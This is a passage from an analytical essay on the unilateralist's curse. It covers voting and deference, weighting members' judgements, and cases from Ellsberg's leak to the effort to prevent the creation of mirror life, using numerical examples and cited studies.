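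In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is unknown. Everyone wants the alternative if the cost is low and the status quo if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is high. If the uninformed voters all choose the status quo because the cost is probably high, any one of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter who knows that the cost is low would do that, so an uninformed voter would be decisive only when the status quo is the wrong choice.

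Switching to the alternative doesn't help, because if all the uninformed voters did so, each would then prefer to vote for the status quo. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide and the group always chooses correctly. An uninformed voter who joined in could change the result only by cancelling out an informed voter's vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse. An actor in a unilateralist situation reasons the same way when they ask what their choice is worth if it turns out to be decisive.

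If the four ordinary members of our panel abstain, its accuracy rises from 79% to 90%. But they have to abstain together. If only one abstains and a coin toss settles ties, accuracy falls to 76%, because a vote among four people is sometimes tied. No ordinary member would want to abstain first, so somebody has to suggest that they all do. The voting rule must also count only the votes cast, because if launching requires three yeses out of five, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

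Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested the theory in 240 elections. Each voter either learned the correct answer or learned nothing. Some elections also included "partisans", who always voted for the same option. With no partisans and two equally likely options, the theory predicts that all uninformed voters will abstain. With partisans, it predicts that some uninformed voters will vote for the other option to cancel out the partisans' votes, even if they think that option is less likely to be right.

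The uninformed voters largely did what the theory predicts. They did not adjust completely, and individuals varied. But Battaglini and colleagues found turnout, margins of victory and decision quality close to the predictions, and they reject the idea that voters ignored the strategic problem.

A group's accuracy depends greatly on whether its uninformed voters abstain. Suppose seven nonpartisan voters each have a one in four chance of learning the answer. If the uninformed voters guess, the majority is right 76% of the time. If they abstain, and a coin toss settles the result when nobody is informed, the group is right 93% of the time.

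People coped better here than in the box game, where they barely adjusted to the number of players. The problem may have been easier, since voters who have learned nothing know they have nothing to contribute. An ordinary member who is right 60% of the time has some evidence and may not realise that someone else's is much better. The experiment is therefore encouraging about people who know they are uninformed, but we can learn little from it about careless actors who think they are well informed.

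### How people weight a partner's opinion

Two perception experiments studied people who had to discover how reliable their partners were. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display had the higher-contrast patch. If the two disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer.

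When they could talk freely, pairs of people with similar visual sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone, even without feedback on whether their answers were right. Pairs with very different sensitivities did worse than their better member did alone.

Bahrami and colleagues explain both results with a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are. In the model, a person's confidence is the strength of their impression divided by the spread of their errors. Adding the two confidences together gives each impression a weight of 1/σ, but the best weight is 1/σ². The less reliable partner therefore has too much influence. If the two sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, where sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's sensitivity is

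(s₁ + s₂)/√2

With ideal weights, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). The two formulas give the same result when the partners are equally sensitive, and the pair is then 41% more sensitive than either partner. Under the first formula, a pair beats its better member only if the weaker member is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive as the stronger.

Our careless actor is 25% as sensitive as a careful one. When an initiative is worth −1, the careful actor alone wrongly approves it 2.3% of the time. If the two combine their confidence as in the model, they wrongly approve it 3.9% of the time. Ideal weights would lower this to 2.0%, which is barely better than the careful actor alone.

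Mahmoodi and colleagues used a similar task to measure the weights directly in *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures* (2015), with pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. They compared how much each person relied on their partner's opinion with how much they should have, given the two partners' accuracy. People gave the two opinions nearly equal weight even when one partner was clearly better, so the better partners relied too much on the other person and the worse partners too little. Neither telling people about the difference in their performance nor paying them for accurate joint decisions removed the bias.

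If our careful and careless actors simply averaged their estimates, they would wrongly approve the initiative 17% of the time, about seven times as often as the careful actor alone. But treating a partner as an equal is a reasonable starting point when neither knows who is better, and it may keep both partners willing to cooperate. The bias is harder to defend when people have good evidence that their reliability differs, as some of the participants did. In both experiments, pairs made quick, repeated decisions on simple visual tasks, so the size of the bias might differ in a committee that discusses one initiative for months.

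### Estimating the weights

These calculations assume that the group knows how reliable its members are. Usually it has to estimate this, and using a bad estimate can be worse than using none. If our panel let a randomly chosen member decide, it would be right only 66% of the time. Delegating to the supposed expert improves on a simple majority only if the panel is at least 62% sure it has chosen the right person.

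Past decisions can provide that confidence. Suppose every member has the same number of past decisions on record, and the panel follows the member with the best record, breaking ties at random.

| Past decisions per member | Chance of choosing the expert | Accuracy of following that member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 66% |
| 3 | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 65% | 79% |
| 10 | 83% | 85% |
| Expert known | 100% | 90% |

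With three past decisions, the panel would do better to vote equally than to follow the member with the best record. With five, the two methods do almost equally well, and with ten, following the best record is better. Five decisions are enough for the best record to match equal voting only because the expert is so much better than everyone else.

If the best member is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, the best weighted vote is right 72.1% of the time and a simple majority 71.7%. To distinguish a 70% member from a 60% member with reasonable confidence, the panel would need about 180 past decisions from each. A group whose members differ only moderately in reliability should therefore use equal weights, because weighting would require a long record of decisions and add little accuracy.

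Often nobody knows which past decisions were right. Grofman and colleagues describe how to score members in such cases by how often they agree with the majority. In a large group of independent and fairly competent members, the majority is nearly always right, so agreeing with it is a good sign of reliability. The method works much less well on our panel, where the expert agrees with the majority 79% of the time and each ordinary member 70%. Grofman and colleagues suggest weighting each vote in proportion to how far the member's score exceeds 50%, but on our panel this would produce the same decisions as a simple majority.

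The method can also reward copying. If the four ordinary members all repeat one person's verdict, they always form the majority and score 100%. The expert agrees with them only 58% of the time and so looks like the worst judge on the panel.

Shapley and Grofman suggest that members without a record could rate one another's competence, and that the group could combine the ratings through repeated adjustment. This draws on what colleagues know, but people may rate a senior or fluent colleague too highly. Asking members to rate themselves is riskier. Suppose the careless actor with a spread of 2 claims a spread of 0.25, while the four careful actors truthfully report 0.5. The careless actor then gets half of the total weight, and the group's chance of approving an initiative worth −1 is 16%, compared with almost zero if all five report truthfully and 1.3% if their votes are weighted equally.

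Equal weights limit how much damage one overconfident or powerful member can do. A group that uses unequal weights could reduce this risk by fixing them before anyone proposes an initiative, basing them on records that others can check, and capping any one member's weight. The cap would sometimes stop a real expert from deciding alone, but the group could set it by comparing that loss with the harm that someone wrongly taken for an expert could do.

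### Who should have a vote

Under equal voting, adding members can make a group less accurate. If two ordinary members, each with 60% accuracy, join an expert who had been deciding alone, the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 79%. If more members with 60% accuracy joined, the group would need more than thirty people in total before a simple majority matched the expert's accuracy. With correct weights, an extra member never makes the group less accurate, because the group can give that member's vote a weight of zero.

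A group might instead give equal votes to a few selected members. *Inferiority of restricted majority decision rules* reports that, for any group, the worst weighted majority rule is one of these restricted rules. On our panel, accuracy would be 60% if only one ordinary member voted, compared with 79% if everyone did. Selecting voters is a form of weighting, and it goes wrong in the same way if the group selects the wrong people.

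Overall reliability isn't always the right basis for selection either. In *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*, Daoust (2022) imagines a jury that faces ordinary questions 65% of the time and unusual ones 35% of the time. Regular jurors are right on 99% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the unusual ones. "Erratic" jurors are right on 10% of the ordinary questions and 90% of the unusual ones, or 38% overall.

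A majority of five regular jurors is right about 82.5% of the time. Replacing two of them with erratic jurors raises this to about 91%. The three regular jurors can usually outvote the erratic ones on ordinary questions, and the erratic jurors supply knowledge that the others lack on unusual questions. Weighting jurors by their overall records would give the erratic ones negative weights and lose this advantage. If the group can recognise the type of question, it should use separate weights for each type. Daoust suggests that the same problem could arise when funding agencies choose people to screen research proposals.

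Members with different sources can also be worth including even if they are somewhat less reliable. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* models judges as people who consult sources of varying quality and may share some of them. Suppose three members all rely on one source that is right 80% of the time. They will always agree, and be right 80% of the time. If two of them switch to separate sources that are each right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 83%, even though those two members are now less reliable.

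Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, note that when votes carry unequal weights, the best rule is not anonymous, since it matters who voted which way. Whoever counts the votes has to know how each member voted, which may discourage junior members from disagreeing with senior ones. If junior members start to copy their seniors, their votes will add less information than the group would expect from their records.

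Delegation, like voting, works only if everyone complies. Suppose the panel delegates the decision to the expert, but one ordinary member still acts whenever they favour the initiative. The chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead then rises from 10% to 46%. With a simple majority vote that everyone respects, it would be 21%. If the ordinary members will comply only when they have an equal vote, the panel is safer using a simple majority.

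## How far to defer to the group

A group rule works only if people accept it, and many unilateralist situations have no rule at all, so Bostrom and colleagues also address the individual actor. Under their principle of conformity, anyone who acts out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce their likelihood of launching or blocking the initiative alone "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the case will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when every actor follows it, we would expect the curse to cause neither too many initiatives nor too few.

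The principle sets a target but does not specify how to reach it. In the example with five actors and an initiative worth −1, each naive actor launches 16% of the time. For the group to launch no more often than one person deciding alone, each actor would have to launch only 3.4% of the time. Actors can become more restrained by sharing evidence, raising their thresholds or accepting a procedure such as a vote.

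Someone who raises their threshold because of what the others' inaction implies has changed their mind about the initiative, whereas someone who accepts a vote can still think the majority is wrong, and say so, as long as they don't launch. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for this second approach.

The group benefits when members keep their own beliefs, even if they act as the group decides, because a vote is more accurate than one person's judgement only if the members don't all copy the same opinion. If they adopted the group's beliefs as well, the vote would no longer provide the evidence that makes it sensible to follow the group's decision.

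Where laws or customs already determine who decides, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to them, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. National laws are less useful for a project that many countries could host, because even if every laboratory obeys its own government, the project can go ahead as long as one of those governments allows it.

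How binding conformity is depends on one's moral theory. Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, so they could regard conformity as a duty. Others could treat it as a practical guide to serving the common good.

### When the others ignore the principle

The definition of lifting the curse assumes that everyone complies, so the principle is a poor guide for an actor whose peers do not. If four of the five actors are naive and the fifth uses 1.13, the best threshold when all five share it, the chance that somebody launches the initiative worth −1 falls only from 58% to 51%.

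The fifth actor still has reason to hold back, because the group loses almost nothing when the four naive actors will launch nearly every good initiative anyway. The best threshold in this position is the 3.3 given earlier, far stricter than the one that would be enough if everybody complied.

The others may instead be people who would never act, because they are afraid or have not considered the question. The fifth actor's best threshold is then 0, the same as for someone deciding alone. An actor who kept the threshold at 1.13 would miss 55% of initiatives worth +1 instead of 16%, and the average gain would fall from 0.28 to about 0.2. The right amount of restraint therefore depends on why the others are holding back, which the principle as worded does not mention.

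### Ellsberg and the dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Judging by history, it is not clear that universal conformity to the principle would have done more good than harm. Much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks and dissidents, despite hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to suppress them.

Some famous dissenters are poor counterexamples to the principle because the model covers only people who share a goal and differ in their estimates. Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom in the United States, did not share a goal with the slaveholders, so the principle gave her no reason to defer to them.

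Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, is a harder case. The papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues write that if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would apparently have had to conclude that nobody should leak them. Many people who admire the leak would take this as a reason to reject the principle.

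The vote is less decisive than it looks, though. Some of Ellsberg's peers had worked on the policies that the papers discredited, so they may have preferred secrecy for reasons other than the common good. Leaking could also mean prison, and Ellsberg faced criminal charges until a judge dismissed them in 1973.

Silence is weaker evidence against a leak when people are afraid to leak. Suppose twenty peers had read the papers and judged independently, each with an 84% chance of being right about a leak, but only one in twenty of those who favoured leaking dared to do it. Each peer would then stay silent 96% of the time if a leak was good and 99% of the time if it was harmful. The silence of all twenty would be only about twice as likely if the leak was harmful as if it was good. One colleague's refusal would be stronger evidence, at 5.3 to 1, if it reflected his judgement and not fear. If Ellsberg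 started from even odds and was as reliable as his peers, he could still have put the chance that a leak was good at 72% after taking their silence into account.

That calculation concerns his peers' silence. If most of them would have called the leak harmful in a secret ballot, he would have had much more reason to doubt himself. We don't know whether they would have, and he could hardly have asked them without revealing his plan.

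### Do the replies work?

The first reply from Bostrom and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is that extreme successes may stand out in memory. This is a good reason to distrust a list of heroes, but it doesn't show that dissent did harm on balance, because a few extreme successes can outweigh many failures. If one unilateral act in twenty gains 50 and each of the others loses 1, the average is a gain of 1.55 even though nearly all of them fail.

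They also reply that other pressures may have held people back. If past scholars were far too deferential, the curse could have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. The curse would still be a real effect, but removing it would have made things worse.

This is plausible for the number of initiatives, but it also matters which ones go ahead. Suppose that only 21% of the actors who favour an initiative dare to launch it. Five otherwise naive actors will launch an initiative worth −1 about 16% of the time, as one fearless judge would. But they will miss 37% of initiatives worth +1, because fear stops people with excellent evidence as often as people with poor evidence. Five fearless actors with a threshold of 0.83 would launch the harmful initiative just as often but miss only 1.5% of the good ones. If the frightened actors also adopted the threshold of 1.13, they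 would miss 60% of the good ones.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that conformity would do harm in a group that is already too reluctant to act. They argue that science today is probably not such a group, since scientists win prizes for being original and first. This seems right for laboratories racing to publish, but it is much less convincing for whistleblowers, who can still lose their careers or freedom. Even in science, a researcher who defies accepted opinion may struggle to find funding.

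Arguing about the specific harms of each proposal instead of applying the principle may not help, because naive actors have already considered those harms, and the person who launches a harmful initiative is the one who underestimated them.

The last reply is that the electorate could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg's leak. But nearly any dissenter can find some group that agrees with them. Thomas Austin, for example, could probably have won a vote on releasing rabbits among his fellow landowners. A wider electorate restrains an actor only if the actor chooses it before knowing how it would vote, and for a reason such as who holds relevant evidence or who would bear the harm. Bostrom and colleagues don't provide a rule for choosing the electorate, so the principle might avoid condemning Ellsberg, but this reply doesn't establish that it does.

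### When society already corrects the mistake

Armstrong accepts the argument for the principle but doubts that people need it very often. Although a city could probably afford an aerosol programme, he thinks it very unlikely that a city would start a major project over the world's objections. Countries usually settle such matters through long and tedious negotiations, as they have with pollution, and share information and estimates as they negotiate. He draws on an idea he traces to the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions hold collective wisdom about past problems. If so, individuals don't have to reason perfectly for the result to be acceptable.

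He adds that society can gain from ventures that are individually mistaken. An entrepreneur who pursues an idea most people consider worthless will probably fail, so the curse is a fair warning to them. But it is not a good argument against entrepreneurship, because a market economy depends on people trying ideas that go beyond common wisdom. Courts, politics and academia also use biased participants by setting them against one another.

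The argument about entrepreneurs works because most of a failed venture's losses fall on its founders and backers, who can limit those losses, as the partners in a venture capital fund do. It does not extend to failures that harm everyone. Institutions can also be slow. Mexico's government, for example, announced a ban on aerosol experiments only after a company had launched its balloons.

Armstrong sees the same limits. He writes that researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work by citing internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities and the general value of knowledge. These defences are standard for ordinary research, but he sees no reason to think they suit a small risk of an extreme disaster. He adds that a large technology company can release a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it,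 while they can more easily deal with a small company's mistake. Someone deciding how far to defer could therefore ask who would catch a mistake and whether they would catch it in time.

### A majority with one source

Reviewers who share the researchers' priorities may add little to the researchers' own judgement. The same is true of any majority whose members take their opinion from the same source, and this is probably the best reason for a dissenter not to defer automatically.

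Suppose ninety people out of a hundred take their view of an initiative from one adviser, who is right 80% of the time. The other ten judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. The adviser's view always wins a majority vote, but the ninety votes provide no more evidence than the adviser's judgement alone, which has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If the other ten all disagree with the adviser, their combined odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the adviser has only a 6% chance of being right.

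A dissenter could easily misuse this argument by treating opponents as followers and allies as free thinkers. Dissenters who all rely on the same article also amount to one judgement. The count must also include independent people who agree with the majority. If the ten independent people split six to four against the adviser, the adviser is still 64% likely to be right. A dissenter who wants to discount a majority should be able to name the source the majority relies on and show that their own side doesn't rely on a similar one.

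### The pause on recombinant DNA

The American microbiologists who suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974 decided by consensus rather than by majority vote. Those who agreed to stop were largely the people who could have done the experiments, so the agreement covered the actors who mattered most.

Nearly everyone at the Asilomar conference that ended the pause was a scientist. The public had no vote, though it would have shared the harm from an accident. The scientists knew the experiments best, but their careers depended on resuming them. The pause was easier to accept because it was temporary. It lasted less than a year, so if the research was good, its benefits were only delayed.

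### Holding back mirror life

Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, an initiative that nobody can yet carry out. This hypothetical form of life would be built from mirror images of the molecules in known organisms. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, whereas a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on the shapes of molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

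Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years before anyone could create mirror life. A single success could cause a global disaster that might be impossible to reverse. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research institute RAND, notes that people might try because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risks. Such people are the optimists who determine the outcome in the basic model.

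A few years ago the majority was on the other side. In *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, DeMarco quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass on a 2018 US National Science Foundation workshop. Of the 80 or 90 synthetic-cell researchers in the room, Glass says, "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". The foundation gave one group $4 million the following year. Because these researchers all worked in the same field, their agreement was much weaker evidence than 80 independent judgements would have been, and few of them are likely to have been experts on immune systems.

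According to The New York Times (2024), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt came to take the danger seriously and raised it with biosecurity experts at the funder Open Philanthropy. The principle of conformity gave him no reason to keep quiet, because raising a concern neither launches nor blocks an initiative.

In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* (Axios, 2024, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*). They recommended that nobody create these bacteria or permit research with that aim unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders make clear they won't support such work (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Research on mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, could continue.

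JCVI, the institute where Glass works, notes that several of the authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Their change of mind is particularly strong evidence, just as an objection counts for more when it comes from someone who likes most plans.

There has been no binding vote on mirror life, and no body with authority over all the possible actors has ruled on it. Funders and governments have each made their own choice. Ireland reports that by February 2026 several American funders had refused to support creating mirror life and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium, but there was no sign of one. Participants at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe.

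The United States went further in July 2026 by barring federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* quotes a footnote that extends this to creating mirror organisms.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by co-hosts of a conference in Singapore in late September 2026, reports that no globally binding prohibition existed after that meeting and that many of the funding restrictions do not cover privately funded work. A laboratory that one funder turns away can still try another. The group of possible actors may also grow. The United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, warned in March 2026 that further progress could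 make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create.

A growing number of institutions oppose mirror life, but their judgements are not fully independent. One organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that the fund has also coordinated conferences at institutions in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. Many participants have probably relied on the technical report that accompanied the original warning. None of this suggests that the warning is wrong, and the workshop's speakers did not simply repeat it. The National Academies' summary includes the view that it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. But a sceptical laboratory should give ten endorsements that rest on one report less weight than ten independent judgements.

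A more formal process has begun. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page lists four co-chairs, with posts in the United States, Europe and China. They serve as individuals, so they cannot commit their governments, and the group can only make recommendations. Some scientific communities joined the discussion late. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter about biological risks, still listed a meeting with Africa's national science academies among the fund's future plans. Almost none of the people a mirror bacterium could harm have taken part in the discussion.

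A laboratory that thinks the danger is exaggerated has a much stronger case for deferring than Ellsberg did. Its peers can speak freely, so it can learn more from their objections than it could from the silence of frightened peers. It would also lose little by waiting if mirror molecules provide most of the benefits, as the Singapore hosts believe, although DeMarco mentions that mirror bacteria could produce such molecules in large quantities.

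Researchers disagree more about the steps that lead towards an organism. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins, could simplify drug production but would also bring mirror life closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but that he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living organism or synthetic cell.

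Fady's centre has also listed experiments that could test the warning without bringing anyone closer to creating mirror life, including tests of whether an immune system would fail to detect mirror bacteria. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them, but the evidence about immunity is less certain. The experiments would give both sides evidence independent of the original report.
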